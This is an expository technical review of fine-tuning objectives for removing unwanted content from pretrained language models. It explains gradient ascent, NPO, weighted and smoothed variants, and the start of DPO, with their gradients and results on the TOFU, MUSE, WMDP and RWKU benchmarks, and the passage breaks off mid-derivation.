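# Fine-tuning objectives for removing refused content from pretrained language models

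## What removing refused content means and how it is measured

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Refused content is text or knowledge that the model has learned but that its developer has decided it should not produce, such as a private person's medical history, whole pages of a copyrighted novel, or advice on making a virus easier to spread. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned that material. Researchers mostly attempt this by fine-tuning, which is a short period of further training on a small, chosen set of texts.

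The effect of fine-tuning depends on the objective, the formula that turns the model's predictions into a single number (the loss) that training reduces. Four objectives act directly on the probability the model gives a text. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the refused text, making that text less probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a replacement answer over the refused one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the part of DPO that lowers the probability of the refused answer. A binary classification objective labels each text acceptable or refused and trains the model's own score to match the label.

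### How a model assigns probability to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(first token | x) × p(second token | x, first token) × … × p(last token | x, all earlier tokens)

A product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Suppose a model gives each of an answer's 20 tokens a probability of 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of only 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, even though the model has clearly learned it. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In this example, the log-probability is 20 × log 0.8, or about −4.5 (all logarithms here are natural). The prediction loss on a text is minus its log-probability,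 often divided by the number of tokens so that long and short texts are comparable. Pretraining lowers this loss over the whole training corpus.

Nothing in this procedure keeps refused content out. A model predicts text about a real person better once it has learned facts about that person, so training leads it to learn them. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, tested three open model families and found that the models had memorised the Wikipedia pages of famous people better than those of obscure subjects. They add that one such fact may come from many documents, which makes it nearly impossible to find them all. Some refused content does not appear in any document. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that a model can learn a general pattern, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, from many texts, none of which is the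 obvious one to delete. The model's parameters also contain no separate entry for the pattern that an engineer could find and delete.

### Three aims under one name

Researchers use the term "unlearning" for three different outcomes that a developer might want when a user asks about refused content.

One goal is for the model to refuse, with a reply such as "I cannot provide information on that". The 2026 paper *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* gives the corresponding loss as −log p(refusal | question) and lists it alongside losses that lower the probability of the target text.

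Lowering that probability is a separate aim. The developer picks the refused answer, perhaps with some paraphrases, and trains the model until their total probability is at most some small α. This aim doesn't specify what the model outputs instead, which could be a refusal, a wrong fact or gibberish.

The strictest aim is for the unlearned model to match one trained from scratch on all the original data except the part to be forgotten. The two models should give every answer the same probability, including answers that happen to be right.

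These aims agree only in special cases. According to *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026), a refusal is the correct target only if the retrained model would also refuse, and suppressing a group of answers is correct only if the retrained model would give that group almost no probability. For example, suppose an invented novelist, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. A retrained model that has never seen her name will guess her genre, sometimes correctly. If it gives "historical fiction" a probability of 0.15, a method that lowers this to 0.01 ends up 0.14 below the retrained model. More generally, Cong and colleagues prove that if the retrained model gives a group of answers probability ρ and the method lowers it to α, the two models differ by at least ρ − α in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any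 set of answers. Suppressing a smaller group does not solve the problem, because paraphrases outside it can still reveal the content.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "unlearning" should be reserved for methods that aim to match a retrained model. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as likelihood suppression, and DPO with refusal templates as behavioural refusal. In one of their examples, a model has been trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still keep the reasoning ability it gained from it, so it would pass a test of refusals but fail a comparison with a retrained model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes three similar levels, from weakest to strongest: changed behaviour under ordinary prompts, weakened internal representations, and equivalence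 with a model that never saw the data. The 2026 survey places most gradient-based methods at the weakest level.

The wider usage has persisted, and there are decent reasons not to treat the retrained model as the only goal. One is that this model is usually unavailable. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that retraining at this scale is generally infeasible and that outside auditors cannot access the training data. They settle for a looser goal, in which the model no longer memorises the forgotten material but preserves everything else.

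A deeper objection to using retraining as the standard is that a retrained model may still produce the refused content. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks for this reason. They note that an image model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him, because generative models generalise. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and also accept that a retrained model may invent answers where it lacks evidence. They reply that a developer who wants the model not to answer, regardless of what the remaining data support, has a policy goal and should say so.

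That reply seems right. Someone who demands erasure of personal data under European privacy law is asking for something close to the retrained model. A developer worried about pathogens needs something different, because a retrained model that works out the protocol from the remaining biology papers would still be a failure. Developers decide what counts as refused content, so much of it falls on the policy side. The retrained model is still a useful comparison there, mainly because it shows how a model behaves when it really does not know something.

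### The parts of the training objective

The forget set contains the training examples that represent the refused content, and the retain set represents the acceptable content that the model should keep. Strictly defined, the two sets make up the whole training corpus. But nobody fine-tunes on an entire pretraining corpus, so in practice the retain set is a sample of the rest of the corpus or a substitute for it.

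The reference model is a frozen copy of the model as it was before the fine-tuning began. (Some authors use the phrase for the retrained model, which is nearly the opposite thing: the reference model still knows everything.) Write p for the model under training and p_ref for the reference model. The log-ratio of an answer y to a prompt x is

r = log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)

Before fine-tuning, the two models are identical, so r is 0 for every text. A negative r means that fine-tuning has lowered the answer's probability to eʳ times its original value. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and DPO both base their losses on r.

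Training on the forget set alone gives the model no reason to stay good at anything else. The usual remedy is to add a second part to the loss. In the form that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, use, the general objective is

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

where λ is zero or more and sets how much weight the retain term carries. Two retain terms are common. The simpler is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set:

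L_retain = − average over the retain set of log p(y | x)

The other uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when they are the same. At each position in a retain-set text it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token v:

KL(p_ref ‖ p) = sum over v of p_ref(v) × log [ p_ref(v) / p(v) ]

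L_retain is then the average of this over the retain set. Papers differ on the order of the two models. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) puts the original model first, as here, which penalises the trained model most for giving low probability to tokens that were likely under the original. Zhang and colleagues put the trained model first, which penalises it most for giving high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the original.

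The prediction loss continues training on the retain texts, so the model can keep improving at them. The KL term instead keeps the model close to the reference model's full distribution of predictions, including its mistakes, and requires running the reference model at every training step. Cong and colleagues point out that some of the original model's predictions on retain prompts may themselves come from the forget set, in which case the KL term preserves a little of the content that should be removed.

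### What the four main benchmarks measure

A low score on questions about the forget set is weak evidence of forgetting by itself. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, notes that indiscriminate refusal, random guessing, or a model too damaged to answer anything could also produce a low score. The paper therefore recommends a separate test for each. The four most widely used benchmarks all test both forgetting and what the model should retain, but they define forgetting differently.

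TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled experiment. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs to teach it about them. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model could not have learned the facts from any other source. A fair stand-in for the retrained model also takes little compute to make, since it only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the authors it should keep.

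The central measurement is the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, it is the average probability of five false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the true answer, with every probability adjusted for length. The test uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. For Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase gives historical fiction as her "primary literary genre", and one of the false answers gives romance instead. Computing the ratio over the whole forget set produces one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the model that was never trained on the authors. The forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models, and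 it should not be read as a percentage of facts forgotten. A given gap is harder to detect with the 40 questions in the smallest task than with the 400 in the largest.

TOFU reports model utility separately, as the harmonic mean of nine scores. The scores come from applying three measures (probability of the right answer, word overlap with it, and truth ratio) to three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts. One score near zero brings the harmonic mean close to zero, whereas an ordinary average could stay high if the other eight scores were good.

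*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books, and fine-tunes base models that had not been trained on them. In the news task, the forget set holds 0.8 million tokens and the retain set holds 1.6 million tokens of other articles. In the book task, the retain set is a fan encyclopaedia about the same stories. This makes the boundary harder because the model should lose the novels but keep what the fans wrote about them.

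The benchmark has six criteria. The unlearned model should not continue a passage word for word, should not answer questions about its content, and should not reveal that the passage was ever in the training data. It should keep its knowledge of the retain set, and it should go on doing so as the forget set grows and as deletion requests arrive one after another. The first two tests use ROUGE, a score for overlap with the true text. The third uses a membership inference attack, a statistical test that guesses from the model's loss whether a text was in the training data. The attack's accuracy is summarised by its AUC, a number near 0.5 when it does no better than chance, and the leakage score is

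PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

The best score is zero. A large negative score means that the model still fits the forgotten texts like training data. A large positive score means that it fits them worse than texts it was never trained on, which also makes them identifiable.

MUSE's retrained models show why zero is the wrong target for the other tests as well. On questions about the forgotten news articles, the model before unlearning scores 63.9 and the retrained model, which never saw the articles, scores 33.1. A score of 0 would therefore mean that unlearning had removed more than what the model learned from those articles.

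WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, does not use a retrained model for comparison. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry (a later release has 3,668). To avoid publishing dangerous information, the experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. The forget set consists of biology papers and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub on related topics, while the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still uses this arrangement in 2026. Accuracy on WMDP should fall, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, should not. Li and colleagues also use MT-Bench, a test of conversation, to check that the model still writes fluently.

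Zephyr-7B, one of the models in the original study, scores 65.5 per cent on the biology part before unlearning. The target is 25 per cent, the score from guessing on four-choice questions. A model that always ranked the correct answer last would score 0 but would still have the knowledge, and anyone who noticed could recover the answers by reversing the ranking. The same study introduced the method that became RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set while keeping those on the retain set near their original values.

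Developers often lack the documents containing the content they want removed, so RWKU, a benchmark from Jin and colleagues, supplies the names of 200 famous people and no training text. To get a forget set, the team has the model write about each person and trains on that text. The 13,131 items that test forgetting include 3,268 blanks to fill in, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, which include role play, questions in other languages and questions that give a fact and ask for the person. Another 11,379 items test whether the model retains related knowledge. For example, a model made to forget Stephen King should fail to name the author of *The Shining* but still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Further tests cover reasoning, truthfulness and fluency.

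The choice of benchmark therefore determines which aim a method gets credit for. TOFU and MUSE first inject the knowledge by fine-tuning (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025, *OpenUnlearning*), so they can compare the result against a retrained model. WMDP and RWKU test knowledge from pretraining and have no such comparison. This leaves an awkward gap for anyone who wants to remove refused content from a pretrained model. Benchmarks that allow the strict comparison use knowledge added late and from a known source, while those that use realistic knowledge can show only that the model's answers have got worse on the targeted content and not elsewhere.

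### One refused answer at three log-ratios

Suppose the earlier 20-token answer, to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.8 per token, is refused content. Fine-tuning starts with the log-ratio r at 0 and lowers it to −10 and then to −50. Preference and classification losses multiply r by a constant β, which sets how quickly the loss levels off as r changes. Here β is 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues fix for NPO in MUSE.

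| Log-ratio r | Probability of the answer, relative to the reference model | Average probability per token | βr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| −10 | about 1 in 22,000 | 0.49 | −1 |
| −50 | about 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.07 | −5 |

The per-token column assumes that the fall in probability is spread evenly over the answer. At r = −10, the whole answer is about 22,000 times less likely, but each token still has a nearly even chance, so the model may well produce long stretches of the answer. If the entire fall were instead on the first token, that token's probability would drop to about 0.00004 and the other nineteen would stay at 0.8. That model would almost never begin the answer, but would readily complete it once a user typed the first word. Both models have r = −10, so the log-ratio cannot be used to distinguish them.

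At r = −50, if the fall is spread evenly across tokens, the model gives each token a probability of about 7 per cent, and the full answer almost never appears in ordinary output. Lowering r further gains little and can make the answer less likely than text the model never saw. An objective therefore needs to act strongly near r = 0 and weaken before r reaches −50.

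## Gradient ascent on the refused text

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign changed. As a loss to minimise, the objective is simply the log-probability of the refused answer:

L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y | x)

Each step changes the model's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + η × ∇[−log p(y | x)]

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the prediction loss fastest.

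The main argument for gradient ascent is that if lowering the loss on a text taught the model that text, raising the loss should remove it. The practical argument is that developers need only the forget set. They don't need replacement answers or a second copy of the model, and the plain version doesn't need a retain set either.

The reversal is only approximate, though. Undoing a training step exactly would mean adding back the gradient computed at that step, but gradient ascent uses the gradient at the model's current parameters, which later steps have also changed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* also says that ascent does not invert the original training, and cites a proof that it systematically fails to produce forgetting in overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit their training data.

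### Early results, 2019 to 2023

Researchers were training language models on negative examples before anyone called this "unlearning". *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) used gradient ascent to stop small recurrent networks from replying to chat messages with malicious sentences like "no one will help you". He and Glass listed 500 such sentences, used a search algorithm to look for an input that made the model likely to reply with each one, and took gradient ascent steps on the sentence until that input no longer triggered it. They followed every such step with an ordinary training step on normal dialogue, because preliminary runs had shown that the model needed it to keep its original performance.

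On a dataset of Ubuntu conversations, the share of listed sentences that the search could trigger fell from 16.4 per cent to zero. On a second list of similar sentences not used in training, the share fell from 12.6 to 2 per cent. Adding 2,000 machine-written paraphrases to the training list reduced this second share to zero. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 59.5 to 60.4 without the paraphrases and to 62.1 with them.

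Two difficulties seen in later work already appeared here. Words common in the malicious list, such as "you" and "me", also lost probability in ordinary text, so He and Glass left the most common words out of the negative step. Forgetting also extended more fully to rewordings of the malicious text when the training list included rewordings.

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) applied plain gradient ascent to pretrained language models to protect privacy. It reported that larger models forgot the target sequences with little or no loss of general ability, and sometimes improved after a few iterations. This has not held up as a general claim about the method, for reasons that are clear from the gradient.

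The fullest early case for gradient ascent came from Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. The usual way to stop harmful answers at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on people writing good answers. Bad answers are much cheaper to collect, since users report them and testers can provoke them. Yao and colleagues also argued that a large model has enough capacity to tolerate a crude update, and that a developer with little money should first stop the harmful output, even if nonsense replaces it. By that standard they succeeded. The 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT-1.3B gave harmful answers to 47 per cent of the prompts in its forget set before training and to 1 per cent afterwards. On unseen harmful prompts the rate fell from 53 to 3 per cent. Most of the new answers were whitespace or meaningless strings. (The runs behind these figures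 also included a term that held the model's answers to normal prompts near their original form.)

### The gradient on the logits

For every token v in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score z_v, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / sum over all tokens u of exp(z_u)

Let t be the target, the token that comes next in the refused text. Taking logarithms gives

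log p(t) = z_t − log [ sum over u of exp(z_u) ]

and differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂ log p(t) / ∂z_t = 1 − p(t)

∂ log p(t) / ∂z_v = −p(v), for every other token v

Gradient ascent lowers log p(t), so it pushes the target's logit down with strength 1 − p(t) and the logit of every other token v up with strength p(v).

When the model knows the text well and p(t) is 0.99, the gradient on the target token's logit has a size of only 0.01, but this rises to 0.99 by the time p(t) has fallen to 0.01. Ordinary training has gradients of the same size in the opposite direction. The pattern is useful there because updates are strong while a text is new and fade as the model learns it. Under gradient ascent, the updates grow as the model forgets the text, so the forgetting speeds up.

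The 20-token answer from the previous section shows the effect. As before, the fall in probability is spread evenly over the tokens.

| Log-ratio r | L_GA for the answer | Weight on the log-likelihood gradient | Average probability per token | Push on each target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| −10 | −14.5 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| −50 | −54.5 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The weight in the third column is always 1 because L_GA is the unweighted log-likelihood. Under gradient ascent, the gradient is nearly five times as large at r = −50 as at the start. NPO multiplies the same gradient by a weight that shrinks as r falls, and Zhang and colleagues proved that this makes it diverge more slowly than gradient ascent.

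The loss also has no lower bound, because log p(t) goes to minus infinity as p(t) approaches zero. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, tracked the gap in log-probability between the correct token and its strongest competitor. Under gradient ascent this gap fell towards minus infinity, and the model lost its general usefulness within tens of steps. One solution is to train on a bounded quantity. *BLADE* (2026) uses the entropy of the next-token prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, and clamps it below its maximum so that both the loss and its gradient stay bounded.

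*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the growth of the push differently. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and the paper attributes the growth to the factor 1/p, which gives the most weight to tokens the model has already forgotten. The two descriptions agree. The slope of p(t) with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.0099 at both p = 0.99 and p = 0.01. The factor 1/p is about 1 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the products are 0.01 and 0.99. In general the product is 1 − p, so the push on a single logit can never exceed 1, though even a moderate push will wreck a model if it never stops. Some papers speak of "exploding" gradients, and the gradient on the parameters can grow, since it also depends on how strongly the logits respond to the parameters.

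### Harmful answers at a loss of 60

The loss on the forget set is a poor guide to what the model will write. When Yao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with gradient ascent alone, the loss on the harmful examples had climbed above 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still answered harmful prompts with insults and harmful advice. It stopped only at about 1,000 batches, and by then it produced nothing but whitespace in reply to the same prompts.

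In runs of about 1,000 batches, the models also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, one model repeated the word "Answer". Yao and colleagues concluded that training should continue for three to five times more batches after the loss reaches an abnormal level, and that the objective should include other terms to protect the normal answers.

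The scale of the loss may explain part of the discrepancy. The formula sums the loss over all the tokens of an answer. If the reported figure is such a sum, a loss of 60 on a 50-token answer is 1.2 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.3. The model could still produce much of the answer. But the discrepancy would remain even if 60 were an average per token, because the loss covers only the recorded answer, and a model can make one harmful answer extremely unlikely while still being able to give hundreds of others.

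The range between too little gradient ascent and too much can be narrow. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) describes gradient ascent on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had memorised planted secrets. With an unlearning budget of 100, the model still revealed the secrets at a rate of about 0.87, both in its answers and in its written reasoning. At 400, the next budget tested, it revealed no secrets on any of the 360 test questions, but its accuracy on the accompanying questions was also zero. The paper classes this as collapse and discards the gradient ascent runs as uninformative.

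### The missing-targets problem

A developer could avoid collapse by stopping gradient ascent in time, but the objective doesn't specify when to stop. The right time would be when the model's loss on the refused text matches that of a model retrained without that text, and this loss differs from text to text. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing-targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*.

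For some texts, the correct increase in loss is close to zero. In a plain-language account of the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a Harry Potter sentence that could have come from many other books: "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". A model that had never seen Harry Potter might predict it quite well, so raising the loss on it damages the fine-tuned model's knowledge of English without removing anything specific to the novel. The retrained model's loss would be much higher on a sentence full of invented names. A properly retrained model would also do worse on retained texts if the forget set contained similar material.

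Georgiev and colleagues demonstrated the stopping problem with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times. They applied SCRUB, which combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest, and compared its outputs on individual pictures with those of retrained models. For many pictures in the forget set, the outputs first approached those of the retrained models and then moved past them, but this happened at different times for different pictures, so no single stopping time could suit them all.

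The difficulty would largely disappear if the retrained model's outputs were available. Georgiev and colleagues trained the classifier to match those outputs directly, which took less than 5 per cent of the computation of full retraining and rarely overshot. Because anyone who has the retrained model has no need to unlearn, they then estimated its outputs from the measured effect of each training example on each prediction. For CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, this meant retraining between 1,000 and 40,000 models. An approximation that needed a thousandth of the computation worked less well. The full procedure would take too much computation for a large language model.

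A cheaper stand-in for the target is the loss on comparable texts that the model never trained on. Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, matches each forget example with such texts by features like length and subject, and uses their losses to set a band from a lower limit a to an upper limit b. The gradient ascent update then gets a weight of

σ((a − s) / τ)

where s is the example's current loss per token, σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ is a constant, here 0.25. In the paper's illustration a memorised answer starts at a loss of 0.4 and the band runs from 1.4 to 2.2. The weight is then 0.98 at the start, 0.5 at the lower limit and 0.04 at the upper one. An optional second term pulls the loss back down if it goes above b.

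The experiments on MUSE's news articles used this two-sided version. Plain gradient ascent raised the loss per token from 0.58 to 1.87 on the forget articles and from 0.76 to 2.02 on the retain articles, almost the same increase on both. The banded version raised it to 1.56 and 1.67, so it did less damage but was hardly selective. Only 13 per cent of the forget articles ended inside their band, compared with 7 per cent under gradient ascent. In a validation run, 57.5 per cent were below the band after 40 steps and 30 per cent were above it. Ten steps later, 28 per cent were below and 56 per cent above. With another random seed, 93 per cent were still below after 50 steps.

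A target for each text solves only part of the problem, because every update changes parameters that all the texts share. After an article's loss reaches its target band, it keeps changing as training continues on the other texts.

### Where the removed probability goes

The next-token probabilities add up to 1, so other tokens must gain whatever probability the target loses. The derivatives above show that each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the alternatives that were already most probable gain most.

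Suppose that the model is about to name Carmen Montenegro's genre. It gives "historical" a probability of 0.90, "period" 0.08 and "romance" 0.02, and "historical" is the target. For simplicity, let one gradient ascent step of size 1 act directly on the logits. The probabilities become 0.884, 0.094 and 0.022. Most of the probability that "historical" loses goes to "period", which reveals nearly the same fact.

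Suppose training continues until the three probabilities are 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. Another step of the same size changes them to 0.002, 0.875 and 0.123. "Romance" loses almost two-fifths of its probability, although it is not the target. The push is near its maximum even though the target has almost no probability left to lose, so almost all of the effect falls on the other tokens.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect and analyzes it in a simplified model where only the final layer trains. In that model, a single step always lowers the target's probability and raises that of the most probable other token. Among the remaining tokens, probable ones usually gain and improbable ones lose. The shift tends to be stronger when the model is already confident in one alternative or when the target is already unlikely. Raising the highest logit shrinks the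 target's share efficiently because it adds most to the denominator of the softmax. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that the target's probability can also collapse because other logits rise, even if its own logit stays the same.

The most probable alternatives to a whole answer are often paraphrases of it. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to TOFU questions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model before unlearning and sorted them into groups by probability. A second language model judged the most probable fifth to be closest in meaning to the original answers. The researchers then tracked each group's probability during gradient ascent. At first, the most probable alternatives became more likely as the target became less likely. Later, the updates grew too aggressive and the probability of these alternatives collapsed as well. This may explain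 why harmful answers persisted at 200 batches in the 2023 experiment, though nobody has checked it on that model.

After the collapse, the Llama model answered a question about the professions of an invented author's parents by repeating the word "always" until the output ended. Its scores for probability, word overlap and truth ratio were all 0.00, a perfect result on those measures. NPO updates the model more gently, and the extra probability stayed with the paraphrases. One model trained with NPO no longer gave the original sentence about the language an author writes in, but it still stated the fact it was meant to forget, replying "She mainly writes in English".

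Li and colleagues respond by making the model unlearn its own favourite alternatives too. Their token-level version replaces the single target at each position with a mixture:

(1 − λ) × the target token + λ × the model's own most probable tokens

and lowers the log-probability of the whole mixture. A sequence-level version has the model write several confident answers to each forget prompt and adds them to the forget set, much as He and Glass added paraphrases in 2019. On the WMDP questions, gradient ascent with a retain term cut biology accuracy from 64 to 27 per cent, close to guessing, but general knowledge on MMLU fell from 58 to 43 per cent. The sequence-level version reached 26 per cent on biology and kept 54 per cent on MMLU. It too used a retain term, so the comparison supports the choice of what to suppress and does not show that the method is safe without protection.

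### Repairs from 2025

Several groups still lowered the refused text's probability but changed how strongly the objective does this or what else it optimizes.

Wang and colleagues began by measuring the damage at every step. Their gradient effect, or G-effect, is the dot product of two gradients:

G-effect = ∇R · ∇L

Here L is the unlearning objective and R is the prediction loss on the texts being evaluated. A training step moves the parameters against ∇L, so a negative G-effect means the step raises the prediction loss on those texts. A good objective would have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and one of zero or more on all other text.

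Wang and colleagues computed the G-effect for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that was forgetting 5 per cent of the author profiles in TOFU over about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000. It followed the same course at a similar scale on the other data, so the model lost about as much of what it should keep as of what it should forget. The G-effect was most negative between steps 20 and 40, and it was strongest in the early layers, which Wang and colleagues associate with general knowledge. It then returned towards zero, but the damage remained because the effects of the steps accumulate.

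Their repair, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's log-probability by a power of the token's own probability:

L_WGA = average over the forget set of the sum over tokens of p^α × log p

With the weight p^α held constant within each step, the gradient on the target logit has magnitude p^α(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as the token becomes improbable. Wang and colleagues describe this as a form of early stopping. It acts on each token separately, whereas stopping the whole run would treat all tokens alike. They also found that plain gradient ascent can do more good than harm if the developer controls its extent well.

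Weighting gave a moderate benefit in the comparison by Li and colleagues, where every method had a retain term. On their largest TOFU model, with 10 per cent of the authors to forget, it raised the utility score from 0.55 to 0.70 and lowered the forgetting score from 0.45 to 0.41. On WMDP, MMLU accuracy was 48 per cent with weighting and 43 per cent without it, at the same biology score. The weighted method preserves more mostly because it removes a little less, as expected of a method that acts like early stopping.

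Weighting does nothing for the feeble start. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, addresses that end of the problem with the negative log-unlikelihood loss:

L_NLUL = −log(1 − p)

The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), is the prediction loss for the event that the target token does not come next, where p is the model's probability for that token. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by p/(1 − p), so the gradient with respect to the target logit is p. The loss approaches its lower bound of zero as p approaches zero.

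| Probability of the target token | Gradient ascent, 1 − p | Weighted, α = 1, p(1 − p) | Negative log-unlikelihood, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On paper the last column is what one would want. In practice, how much it helps depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Klochkov's preferred optimiser, the mean teacher, holds the model near a slowly moving average of its own earlier versions. With it, gradient ascent and NPO could hardly leave their starting point on MUSE's news articles, while the new loss did so unaided. But most researchers use AdamW, which rescales gradients so that small ones still produce sizeable steps. With AdamW the advantage vanished. Gradient ascent reduced the score on questions about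 the forget articles from 64.2 to 51.2, and negative log-unlikelihood reduced it only to 58.4, with about equal knowledge of the retain articles. (All these runs included a term that kept the model close to a reference on general web text.)

The strongest combination used the new loss, the mean teacher and a modified closeness term. It lowered that score to 40.0, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model. Its privacy leakage score was −6.9 (zero is ideal), compared with 91.9 for gradient ascent. But accuracy on MMLU fell from 40 to 31 per cent. When Klochkov fine-tuned a model unlearned with this method on unrelated instruction data, the MMLU score recovered, and so did most of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The unlearning seems to have partly disabled the model's ability to answer questions, which lowered its scores on both MMLU and the forgotten knowledge.

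Label smoothing, the third kind of repair, gives the model something to learn while it forgets. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pair each forget example with K − 1 "normal" texts, which are either similar in content but harmless or plain safe replies such as "I don't know". A smoothing rate r (unrelated to the log-ratio) sets the coefficients, where a negative coefficient means unlearning and a positive one means ordinary training:

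forget example: −(1 − r(K − 1)/K)

each normal text: −r/K

When r is zero, the objective is gradient ascent. With K = 5 and r = −4, the forget example has a coefficient of −4.2 and each of the four normal texts has a coefficient of 0.8. A positive r would make the model unlearn the normal texts as well. The best forgetting scores on TOFU came from negative values of r.

Pang and colleagues tested three models on the smallest TOFU task. On OPT-2.7B, smoothing raised forget quality from 0.054 to 0.405, where the difference from the retrained model was no longer statistically significant. The model also lost some accuracy on the remaining authors, as its word overlap with the true answers fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On Phi-1.5B, forget quality rose from 0.054 to 0.097. On Llama2-7B, the best smoothed run scored 0.0068, the same as plain gradient ascent. The Llama2-7B result does not fit the paper's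 summary that smoothing beats gradient ascent on every measure.

The method also loses the chief attraction of gradient ascent, which is that it needs no retain data, because the normal texts for TOFU come largely from the retain set. Finding a good r takes trial runs. Pang and colleagues derive a formula for the best value, but that value changes as the model changes, so they fix r in advance and use the formula only to choose its sign. The coefficients sum to −1 for any r, so with the negative values that worked best, the forget example always outweighs the normal texts and the loss can still fall without limit.

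## Direct preference optimisation with a replacement answer

Gradient ascent does not specify what the model should produce in place of the refused text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does so by adding a replacement text to each training example. For a question about an author the model should forget, the example pairs the true answer with a replacement such as "I don't know", and the loss falls as the model comes to favour the replacement.

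The main argument for the method is that a model trained on a well-formed reply should stay fluent. The content of the reply matters too. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested several unlearned models with questions about a famous singer's personal crisis. Models whose training only suppressed the true answer replied with gibberish or with false and damaging claims about her. A developer who removes private information to protect someone has good reason to prefer a refusal.

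### Deriving the loss from a reward model

DPO began as a simpler way to train models on human preferences. In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a single loss can replace the last two steps.

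They start with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It converts two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer y₊ to answer y₋:

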